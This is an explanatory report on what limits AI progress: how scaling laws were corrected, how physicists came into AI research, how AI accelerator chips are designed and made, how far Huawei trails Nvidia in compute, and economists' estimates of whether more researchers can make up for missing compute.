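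The correction also had a flaw. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in three ways how fast the best model size grows with compute, and the third gave an exponent with an uncertainty range of 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and found such narrow ranges implausible. A new fit to the data agreed better with the other two estimates, so the main advice still held. Careful measurement produced the original law and both corrections, and none of these steps required a degree in physics.

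### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

After choosing a model's size, a developer still has to choose the learning rate and other settings from tests on small models. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) uses mathematics to set up a network so that the best values for these settings stay nearly the same as the network grows. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft, had developed the underlying theory in a series of earlier papers.

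Their explanation starts with the central limit theorem, a basic result in probability. If someone adds up n random numbers that are typically about 1 in size and average out to zero, the total is typically about √n in size, which is 10 for a hundred numbers and 100 for ten thousand. Suppose they then want to multiply the total by a constant c so that the result is typically about 1. The best c for a hundred numbers is 0.1, but using that c with ten thousand numbers gives about 10. If they instead set c = α ÷ √n and tune α, the best α is 1 in both cases, so the value found on the small problem also works on the large one.

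Each node in a network also adds up many signals, so a similar problem arises as layers get wider. In one ordinary network, the best learning rate shifted about tenfold as the width grew from 256 to 8,192 nodes. Yang and colleagues derived how the starting weights and learning rates of each kind of layer should depend on width. With Adam, for example, the learning rate for weights between inner layers should be inversely proportional to width. If the number of layers is fixed, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width, so this agrees with the inverse square-root rule the K2 team found by measurement.

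Researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to one with 6.7 billion. The large model beat the published results of the GPT-3 version of that size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as pre-training. The theory covers copying settings to a wider network. Copying them to a deeper network or a longer training run also worked in experiments, but without a comparable theoretical justification. Some settings, such as those that keep a model from memorizing its training data, do not carry over.

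This is a clear case of advanced mathematics saving compute. But Yang and colleagues also released software that applies their rules, so other teams can use the rules without being able to derive them.

### What physicists know and how they work

Dan Roberts, a theoretical physicist, described how his training applies to AI in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Researcher Dan Roberts on What Physics Can Teach Us About AI*, an interview recorded just before he joined OpenAI. Physicists propose a simple model, test it by experiment and revise it, and large neural networks allow many such experiments. Roberts also thinks some of the content of physics carries over. Physicists can derive the ideal gas law from the statistics of molecules, then calculate corrections where it is wrong. He co-wrote a book that tries to explain deep networks in a similar way, starting from their individual weights.

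The rule that training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND operations is the kind of rough estimate physicists like. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token, and about four more when the program works out how to correct the weights. The rule ignores some of the work of comparing tokens with one another, but it is close enough to plan a training run. In a 2025 talk quoted in Buteau's *Lessons from Jared Kaplan*, Kaplan said of his own approach that he had been "asking the dumbest possible question".

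Another physicist, Yao, joined Anthropic in October 2024, when it was starting research for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and moved to Google DeepMind a year later. His earlier research was on quantum systems, according to BestHub's *From Physics to DeepMind*, but in *My infant year as an AI researcher* he compares AI to the physics of the seventeenth century. Robert Boyle measured how the pressure of a gas depends on its volume before anyone knew what heat was, and such laws later helped engineers build heat engines. Yao sees scaling laws as the same kind of knowledge. On this account, a physicist's main contribution to AI is the ability to find reliable patterns without a theory.

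Chemists, economists and experimental psychologists also learn to do this. Yao recommends Anthropic as a starting place for physicists and "maybe" for people with doctorates in other sciences. Both accounts come from people who made the move and found it worthwhile, so they are better evidence that physicists can do this work than that others would do it worse.

### The case against a special role

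Some critics argue that physicists overvalue simplicity. A physicist may treat a messy quantity as if it followed a bell curve because that makes the mathematics manageable, but such simplifications may not suit text from the web or the details of a large training system. In a panel discussion, Jesse Thaler, a physicist at MIT, wondered whether his colleagues should be careful about reducing things too far, though he was talking about problems within physics (Córdova, Browning and colleagues, 2024, *Physics, AI, and the future of discovery*).

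Thaler also thinks physicists are uniquely placed to understand grokking, in which a model trains for a long time without apparently learning anything and then improves suddenly. Thaler compares this to a phase transition, such as a gas turning into a crystal. The comparison may help to explain what happens inside a network without necessarily showing how to build a better one.

Kaplan's advice on model size partly supports the critics. Developers who applied a simple law to models much larger than those it was based on ended up with models that were too large for their data. However, Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the law with another simple one. A simple formula can be useful even when one of its exponents is wrong, because other researchers can see from it exactly what to measure next.

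Sceptics also argue that physicists may be common in AI because they were available and because the people hiring had similar backgrounds. Asked whether the trend was coincidence, herd behaviour or a real fit, Roberts said it was all three. He noted that physicists who left universities used to go into finance and data science. Yao left physics mainly because his field had been short of new experiments for years and offered young people too few chances. daily.dev's *Why the Best AI Founders Are Physicists* similarly cites the high cost of new particle accelerators, and mentions that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has a background in physics. Amodei and Kaplan might well see promise in a physicist that they would miss in a biologist.

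According to BestHub, Anthropic recruits physicists because they learn quickly. That could be true even if the company also favors people like its founders. But a doctorate in theoretical physics is hard to get, so companies that hire physicists may simply be selecting able people. Finding out whether physics itself helps would require comparing physicists with equally able people from other fields who did the same work.

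### Who invented the techniques in use

Another way to test the claim is to look at who invented the techniques in current models. The entries for Hinton and Kaplan match their official biographies. The other entries are based on general knowledge of the researchers' careers, so their details are less certain.

| Technique | What it does | Lead author's training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backpropagation (1986) | Works out how each weight contributed to the error | David Rumelhart: psychology. Hinton, a co-author: psychology and AI |
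| Mixture-of-experts (1991) | Sends each input to a few of many small networks | Robert Jacobs: computer science. Hinton was again a co-author |
| Adam (2014) | Adjusts the weights, with a separate step size for each | Diederik Kingma: computer science |
| Diffusion (2015) | Produces images and other data from noise | Jascha Sohl-Dickstein: biophysics |
| Residual connections (2015) | Let signals bypass layers, so that very deep networks can learn | Kaiming He: information engineering, after undergraduate study of mathematics and physics |
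| Transformer (2017) | Relates the tokens of a passage to one another | Ashish Vaswani: computer science. The eight authors contributed equally |
| Learning from human feedback (2017) | Trains a model on people's choices between its outputs | Paul Christiano: mathematics, then computer science |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Predict error from size, data and compute | Kaplan: theoretical physics |
| Transfer of settings (2022) | Lets developers tune a small model in place of a large one | Yang: mathematics |
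| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention by using less memory traffic | Tri Dao: mathematics, then computer science |

Only Kaplan and Sohl-Dickstein did their doctorates in physics or a closely related field. Computer science is the most common background, and most of the Transformer's inventors share it. Gundlach and colleagues attributed a far larger gain in efficiency to the Transformer than to any other method. Physics training is therefore not required to invent important techniques.

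We can't tell from the table whether physicists do better or worse than other researchers. Two techniques out of ten would be four times the physicists' share if one AI researcher in twenty trained as a physicist, but exactly their share if one in five did. Naming lead authors also leaves out other contributors, such as Amodei, who was the last-named author of the paper on learning from human feedback. The table covers only famous published techniques, so it omits whatever companies keep secret. Yao remarks that researchers working on the core of frontier models no longer write papers, so physicists may have contributed a good deal since 2022 that outsiders can't count.

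All ten techniques, however, depend on some combination of linear algebra, calculus and probability, and a researcher without these could hardly invent or adapt them. Students of computer science, engineering, economics and physics all learn this much, so requiring it excludes few potential applicants. Far fewer people know the mathematics behind Yang's work, though AI systems can now do some research mathematics. A laboratory that wants to use his results needs only someone who can install the software and recognize when the theory doesn't apply to a model.

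## Chip design and manufacture

Yang's mathematics reached other laboratories as software, which costs almost nothing to copy. Laboratories can also use chips without knowing how to design them, but a factory has to make each one. Accelerators can therefore be scarce either because too few people can design good ones or because factories cannot make enough of them.

### From specification to data centre

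Designing an accelerator starts with setting requirements for which models it should run, how fast, and on how much power. Engineers then work through seven stages, several of which overlap.

| Stage | What people do | What typically goes wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | Choose the arithmetic units, memory and connections, and simulate them on the expected models | The models change before the chip is ready |
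| Logic design | Describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog | The description contains mistakes |
| Verification | Test the description in simulation and prove parts of it correct | A rare error escapes |
| Physical layout | Place billions of transistors and route the wires between them | Signals arrive too late, or parts overheat |
| Fabrication | Print the layout onto discs of silicon called wafers, layer by layer | Defects ruin too many dies, the pieces cut from a wafer |
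| Packaging | Join logic dies and memory into one device | A connection fails and wastes all the parts |
| Software | Write the compilers, kernels and communication libraries | The chip works, but programs run slowly or crash |

Nobody can patch a circuit once it is in silicon, so verification takes up a large part of the work. In 1994 Intel found that a few missing entries in a table made its Pentium processor divide wrongly in rare cases, which cost the company $475 million. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of chip projects got a first version fit for production, and three quarters finished late.

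Published estimates of the cost of developing a chip vary with what they include. Reuters reported in February 2025 that sending a finished layout to the factory costs tens of millions of dollars, and that the first chips come back after about six months. It put the cost of an ambitious new chip at up to $500 million, or perhaps twice that with the software and surrounding equipment. OpenAI then had about 40 people working on its first chip and was working with Broadcom, an American company that helps other companies design chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that developing its Blackwell generation cost roughly $10 billion, but this covered several kinds of chip and much new technology.

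Fabrication takes about three months. Machines project a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, etch it into the wafer, and repeat this for dozens of layers. If defects fall at random, the share of dies without any is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, used two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in its Ascend 910C and two of about 400 in the newer Ascend 950. With an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 45% of the smaller ones. A wafer would therefore yield nearly three times as many good pairs. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei made the dies smaller, even though each then does less work. Manufacturers also rescue many flawed dies by switching off the damaged parts.

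Manufacturers then place high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the logic dies. HBM consists of stacked memory dies, and thousands of tiny wires connect each stack to the logic through a base called an interposer. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two logic dies with eight such stacks. If each of these ten parts is attached correctly 99% of the time, about 90% of packages work, but at 95% per part only about 60% do.

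In 2024 Nvidia delayed Blackwell because too few of the chips coming out of production were usable. Huang said the design worked but had a flaw that was entirely Nvidia's fault, and the company had to change one of the stencils used in fabrication.

A well-made chip can still fail for lack of software. CANN is Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. According to Epoch AI, Huawei engineers tried to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, so DeepSeek returned to Nvidia. Others have since reported more success. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a statement by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators.

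### What designers gain by specializing

An ordinary processor has to run any program, so it spends much of its area and energy on fetching instructions, predicting which instructions come next and moving data around. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices. In 2013 Google's engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the company would need to double its computing capacity. They decided to build a chip specifically for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and had it running in data centres 15 months later. The 2017 paper on it, by Norman Jouppi and colleagues, has more than 70 authors.

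The core of the TPU is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs move to the right, running totals move down, and every cell multiplies its input by its weight and adds the result to the total from above. Take a grid of four cells with weights 2 and 1 in the top row and 4 and 6 in the bottom row, and feed in 3 at the top and 5 at the bottom:

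1. The top left cell calculates 3 × 2 = 6. It passes the 6 down and the 3 to the right.
2. The bottom left cell calculates 6 + 5 × 4 = 26, the first result. Meanwhile the top right cell calculates 3 × 1 = 3 and passes it down.
3. The bottom right cell calculates 3 + 5 × 6 = 33, the second result.

The chip read each input from memory once but used it twice. The first TPU had 256 cells in each row and used each input 256 times, which relieves the shortage of memory bandwidth that performance engineers struggle with. Its 65,536 cells each did two operations 700 million times a second, or about 92 trillion operations a second in total. Jouppi and colleagues found it 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and graphics chips of its time at running Google's networks, and 30 to 80 times as fast per watt.

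Google's first TPU could run neural networks but not train them, and its main memory was slow. Four of the six applications tested on it spent much of their time waiting for weights from memory. Later TPUs had faster memory and could also train networks.

Designers also make chips faster by using shorter numbers. A circuit multiplies two numbers much as people do on paper, multiplying every bit of one by every bit of the other. Two 16-bit whole numbers need 256 of these small products, two 8-bit numbers need 64, and two 4-bit numbers need 16. Each halving of the bits has usually only doubled the speed, because the chip also has to move the numbers.

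A common 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. To store the weights 0.012, −0.031 and 0.058, a program divides them by a shared scale of 0.01 and rounds the results to 1, −3 and 6. Multiplying by the scale recovers the weights approximately, as 0.010, −0.030 and 0.060. But if the group also contains a weight of 0.6, the scale has to be 0.1, and the three small weights become 0, −0.05 and 0.05. Newer chips therefore give every 16 or 32 numbers their own scale. Designing such a format takes people who know circuits and people who know how much rounding a network can tolerate.

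### How much of the gain came from design

In a 2023 talk, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided the 1,000-fold gain in the peak speed of its chips over about ten years into four factors. Because the factors multiply, the last column compares them on a logarithmic scale.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 40% |
| Instructions that start a whole block of multiplications at once | 12.5 | 37% |
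| Better manufacturing, from the 28 nm generation to 5 nm | 2.5 | 13% |
| Skipping zeros among the weights | 2 | 10% |

By this count, design contributed a factor of 400 and manufacturing 2.5. But Dally works for a company that designs chips and leaves production to others, and the two contributions are hard to separate. Nvidia's leading chip had about 7 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022. Designers needed the extra transistors, which the factories supplied, to build the new arithmetic units. The last factor in Dally's count applies only to networks with zeros in the right places, which few large language models have.

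Future gains from design may be smaller. Designers have already cut the numbers that chips calculate with from 32 bits to 4, and few bits are left to remove. More of the improvement now comes from putting more silicon into each package. Epoch AI expects TSMC's largest packages to grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### The hardware lottery

Specialized chips do some calculations very quickly and others slowly. Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better.

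Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time did calculations one after another, which suited these methods poorly. Languages such as LISP made it easier to write programs with explicit rules, like the expert systems of that period. Graphics chips, built for video games, changed this because they do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later another team needed only two processor cores and four graphics chips for a comparable task.

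Hooker worries that specialization has since made unusual ideas more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design that Hinton promoted, rely on an operation that ran badly on existing accelerators, so researchers could test them only on a small scale.

The Transformer also suits the available chips, but that is probably not the only reason it succeeded. It can process a whole training passage at once, which suits chips with thousands of arithmetic units, while its predecessor, the LSTM, reads one token after another. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by the number of operations rather than by time, and the Transformer still came out far ahead.

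Chip designers also respond to research. Google built the TPU because neural networks had begun to work, and Nvidia later added circuits for Transformers. This helps ideas that have already succeeded, which supports Hooker's concern about those that haven't. Access to chips can matter as much as their design. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that China's move towards domestic chips can change the techniques people use in training, and DeepSeek's software for the restricted H800 is already an example. If AGI depends on an idea that runs badly on today's accelerators, the people who can design a different chip will become more important.

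### Laboratories with and without their own chips

Google has been designing its own accelerators the longest, and Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have followed. In October 2025 OpenAI announced a plan to install 10 gigawatts of chips that it was designing with Broadcom, starting in the second half of 2026. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 chip vacancies at OpenAI and none at Anthropic. The OpenAI vacancies were mostly for engineers and fit the plan with Broadcom.

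A company that designs a chip saves some of the profit it would otherwise pay Nvidia. Suppose the project costs $1 billion and each chip saves $15,000. The company breaks even at

$1,000,000,000 ÷ $15,000 ≈ 67,000 chips.

A laboratory that needs hundreds of thousands of accelerators can recover the cost of developing its own chip if the chip is good enough and does not arrive too late, but a small laboratory cannot.

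Anthropic has no chip of its own, but it still has access to the largest data centres. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks a site in New Carlisle first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts. Amazon built the site for Anthropic around its own Trainium chips. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI and runs on Nvidia chips, was second with 946 megawatts. Anthropic has been using it since June, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026). Epoch AI (2026) noted in April that Broadcom also planned to sell Google's TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic.

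An AI laboratory can reach the frontier without employing chip designers by using chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A laboratory that designs its own chip still depends on outside factories. Reuters reported that OpenAI's chip, like Nvidia's, would be made by TSMC and use high-bandwidth memory. Another design changes who gets the available production capacity but does not by itself increase it.

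### Huawei as a test

Huawei has experienced chip designers and a large home market, but US export controls limit the machines, chips and memory that Chinese companies can buy. This makes it possible to look at design and production separately. If design skill were the main limit on making AI chips, Huawei should be fairly close to Nvidia.

Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In the full study, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would have the same total peak speed as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's the same as 23 million.

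A lack of energy does not seem to be holding Huawei back. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to examine one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the rooftop cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. The site had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its page on Colossus 2, and the ratios are calculated from the estimates.

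| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 113,000 | about 440,000 | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.72 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Total H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 14 |
| Power for computers (megawatts) | 170 | 946 | 5.6 |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5 |

Colossus 2 has about four times as many chips, and each chip does about 3.5 times as much computing. It also does 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt. Cheap electricity can compensate for lower efficiency. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's brute force AI tactic seems to be working* found a similar difference in efficiency between Huawei's 384-chip system, which draws 559 kilowatts, and Nvidia's 72-chip rack, which draws 145. It adds that electricity prices in China had fallen by nearly 40% in three years.

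The Horinger estimate has a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and Huawei could have put more of its chips in one place. But it had sold only 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Together these would amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has.

Huawei doesn't seem to be short of logic dies either. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer that makes them, could produce tens of millions a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to Ascend chips. Memory is the main problem. Epoch AI estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips use slower memory instead of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Of the rest, 430,000 use foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in earlier, 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM, and only 240,000 use HBM made in China.

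Huawei is probably short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), since it has designed its products to use less of it. One version of the Ascend 950 has slower memory and is meant for reading a user's prompt, where the chip can process many tokens at once. The other has HBM and is meant for writing the answer, where memory speed matters most.

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone, and divided the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

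| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power for each gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

In 2026, getting as much memory as Nvidia would help Huawei far more than matching the performance of Nvidia's chips. By 2028 the two would help about equally, because Chinese memory makers are expanding and Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's.

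Good designers can still produce weaker chips if their manufacturer lacks the best equipment. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it prints each layer in several passes with older ones. TSMC fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Huawei plans to make its chips four times as fast by 2028 but to increase transistor density by only 20%. The remaining factor of 3.3 has to come mostly from larger dies and more dies per package, which make good yields harder to achieve. Huawei's designers are perhaps most competitive in networking. The company plans to join up to 8,192 chips in one system, although distant chips will have to share slower connections.

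The best argument that skill is scarce concerns software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable, buggy and badly documented. But perfect software would not close a 25-fold gap in output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if China bought three million H200s in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

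### Shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment

Nvidia, which has far better access to factories, is also short of memory. It gets about half of the world's HBM, but Epoch AI reports that Nvidia is reducing the memory specifications of its 2027 flagship chip because memory is scarce and increasingly expensive. Better designers could make somewhat better use of the available memory, but they could not increase the supply.

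The International Energy Agency (IEA) also found shortages further along the supply chain. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, it expects data centres to use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, as Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*. The outlook says that slow grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment are limiting growth. In June, the agency had explained in *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) that such bottlenecks had kept its forecast close to the previous year's despite the rise in investment.

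According to International Energy Agency estimates in the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, buyers wait one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are cautious about building new factories because they could be left with unused capacity if demand falls.

Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, concludes from the November outlook that the real bottleneck is power grids, not chips. This may be true of an American company that has bought accelerators and is waiting for a grid connection, but Huawei has electricity and too little memory. Companies can also replace a grid connection more easily than a part of the chip. Colossus 2 started up quickly with gas turbines just across the state border, and Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports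 that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose 70% in 2025. This workaround is limited because turbines have the longest wait of all.

### Why factory know-how is slow to copy

Even a company with enough money cannot set up an advanced chip factory quickly. Production involves hundreds of steps, and a small error in one may show up only when engineers test the finished wafer. They then have to work out which step caused it, change a temperature or a gas flow, and try again. A wafer takes about three months to go through the factory, so twelve full attempts in succession would take three years. In practice, engineers test many changes in parallel and check parts of the process separately, but they cannot shorten the cycle as much as a programmer can by training a smaller model.

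Much of what chip engineers learn is tacit knowledge. Under a policy it called "Copy Exactly!", Intel used to duplicate a successful factory down to details such as the length of pipes, because its engineers could not be sure which differences were harmless.

Experienced people can take this knowledge to new factories and companies. TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona factory from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and brought in technicians from Taiwan. By late 2024 the factory's early yields were reportedly slightly better than those of similar factories in Taiwan. Liang Mong-song, a former senior engineer at TSMC who then worked for Samsung, joined SMIC in 2017, and SMIC later made 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. But hiring him did not give SMIC the most advanced lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these, and China is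 unlikely to have its own version before 2030.

Expanding a process that works is faster than developing a better one. According to estimates cited by Epoch AI, CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, will raise its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. Its technology is still about two generations behind. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's HBM capacity grew 18-fold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

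## Researchers or computing power: estimates of which limits progress

A company that cannot get more chips can still hire more researchers. How much this helps depends on how well researchers can make up for missing computing power. Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula that calculates output from the amount of each input, and several groups have tried to fit one to AI research.

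### A formula for research effort

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a function in which the elasticity of substitution is the same whatever the mix of inputs:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

F is effective research effort, K is the compute a laboratory uses for research, and L is the work of its researchers. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to people. The elasticity of substitution is σ, and ρ is shorthand that keeps the formula readable. The formula is undefined when σ is 1, because ρ is then zero, but its result approaches K^γ × L^(1 − γ) as σ approaches 1.

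Suppose compute and people have equal weights, so γ is one half. Count both as multiples of today's amount, and give the laboratory ten times as many researchers with the same compute. For an elasticity of 0.71 (more exactly 1 ÷ 1.4), ρ is −0.4, and effort becomes

F = (0.5 × 1^(−0.4) + 0.5 × 10^(−0.4))^(−2.5) = 0.699^(−2.5) ≈ 2.4 times today's.

| Elasticity σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | With 100 times | With unlimited researchers |
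| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No ceiling |

With an elasticity of substitution of 0.71, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers grows. Hiring more researchers therefore cannot raise output above 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7.

The elasticity also determines which input limits progress more after the hiring. At an elasticity of 0.71, a laboratory that already has ten times as many researchers gains 61% from doubling its compute and only 20% from doubling its researchers again. At 2.58, it gains 17% from doubling compute and 78% from doubling researchers. At 1, either doubling gives 41%.

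More effort does not bring proportionally faster progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality A of a laboratory's algorithms improves at the rate

θ × A^φ × F^λ,

where θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent φ shows whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If λ were 0.7, for example, 2.4 times the effort would make progress only 1.9 times as fast.

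The figure of 0.71 comes from US manufacturing, where Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that the elasticity between labour and capital was about 0.7. Researchers at Epoch AI used the number for AI because they knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. Whitfill and Wu tried to produce one.

### Two answers from the same four laboratories

Nobody outside a laboratory can see how its output responds to more chips or more staff, so Whitfill and Wu inferred the elasticity from how laboratories spend their money. If a company gets its research effort as cheaply as possible, its compute per employee should follow the rule

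ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ r) + a constant,

where H is the number of employees, w is their pay and r is the price of compute. Imagine that pay stays the same and compute becomes ten times cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.71, the company would use about five times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute would fall by about half relative to pay. With an elasticity of 2.58, it would use 380 times as much and spend 38 times as much on it.

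One estimate uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data are said to cover 27 firm-years, each being one company in one year, although the listed date ranges add up to only 25. Compute became much cheaper relative to pay, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee by even more. The estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

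The second version of the formula changes one assumption, allowing that a laboratory may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as models grow. The input is therefore the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which is research compute divided by training compute and multiplied by a constant. With this change, the estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

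The same facts can support both conclusions. Suppose, for example, that pay stays constant, the price of compute falls by 90%, and the size of training runs and the amount of compute per employee both increase 100-fold.

| | Input is compute | Input is large experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the input relative to pay | Falls to a tenth | Rises tenfold |
| Amount of the input per employee | Rises 100-fold | Stays the same |
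| Elasticity this implies | 2 | 0 |

The company has bought far more compute as compute has become cheaper. It has kept buying the same number of large experiments although each has become more expensive, as it would if its researchers could not do without them. Whether compute or large experiments is the right input to measure depends on how far researchers can learn about large models from small experiments, which spending data cannot show.

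Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has relatively better data. But if it were right, accounting for training compute should not have changed the estimate, and doing so changed it completely.

The data are weak in both cases. No laboratory publishes its research compute year by year, so Whitfill and Wu estimated each one's training compute and multiplied it by a third, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This fixed ratio weakens the second version most, because it makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, so the estimate relies only on changes in staff numbers and prices. The second version also explains nearly all the variation in the data, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because training compute appears on both sides of the equation.

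The ratio is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that drifted over the decade would change it.

The staff numbers include everyone from researchers to office managers. This distorts the estimates unless the mix of roles stayed the same, which is doubtful for companies that went from pure research to selling products. The pay data are reliable for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when financial statements gave total spending on staff. For other years, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports.

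Allowing for uncertainty in the data as well as chance, a rough 95% range is 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and −0.9 to 0.7 for the second. Whitfill and Wu also repeated the analysis in several ways. With DeepMind alone, the two estimates were 2.30 and −0.01, and with only the years from 2020 they were 1.49 and −0.77. When they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute weak complements. That result is qualitatively different from the others, although Whitfill and Wu describe them all as similar.

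The method also assumes that laboratories could buy as much compute as they wanted at the going rental price. If chips were rationed, a laboratory might have used less compute than it wanted, and its spending would then be weak evidence of how well researchers can replace compute.

### Objections to the formula

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that such formulas are a poor guide to AI research, whatever the elasticity. Economists usually estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Using it to predict the effect of a thousand times as much labour goes far beyond that range, and small differences in the elasticity then change the result greatly. With equal weights, the ceiling on effort is 5.7 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.71, but 32 times at 0.83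 and 1,024 times at 0.91.

The formula also treats all researchers as equally able, so it can represent an increase in their number but not in their ability. Forethought mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If that is even roughly right, a laboratory could be short of outstanding researchers while having little use for additional average ones.

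Long-run studies find higher elasticities because businesses have time to adapt, and a value of 1 describes long-run economic growth well. A factory that suddenly doubles its workforce runs out of machines, but over decades its owners can develop methods that need fewer machines per worker. AI researchers could similarly adapt by running smaller experiments, stopping bad ones early or working on methods that need little compute.

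Economic estimates of the elasticity imply that, with today's compute, unlimited, perfectly capable researchers could speed up AI progress by at most 2 to 100 times. Forethought also doubts any ceiling below 10 and is sceptical of one below 30, so it favours an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. This argument rests on intuition, informed by conversations with researchers, and someone who finds a ceiling of 5 believable has no reason to accept it.

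The disagreement over whether progress requires large experiments is easier to test against history. Better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips, as long as the models being tested do not have to become more capable. Sceptics can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Forethought answers that the world has enough compute for fewer such experiments than it did ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

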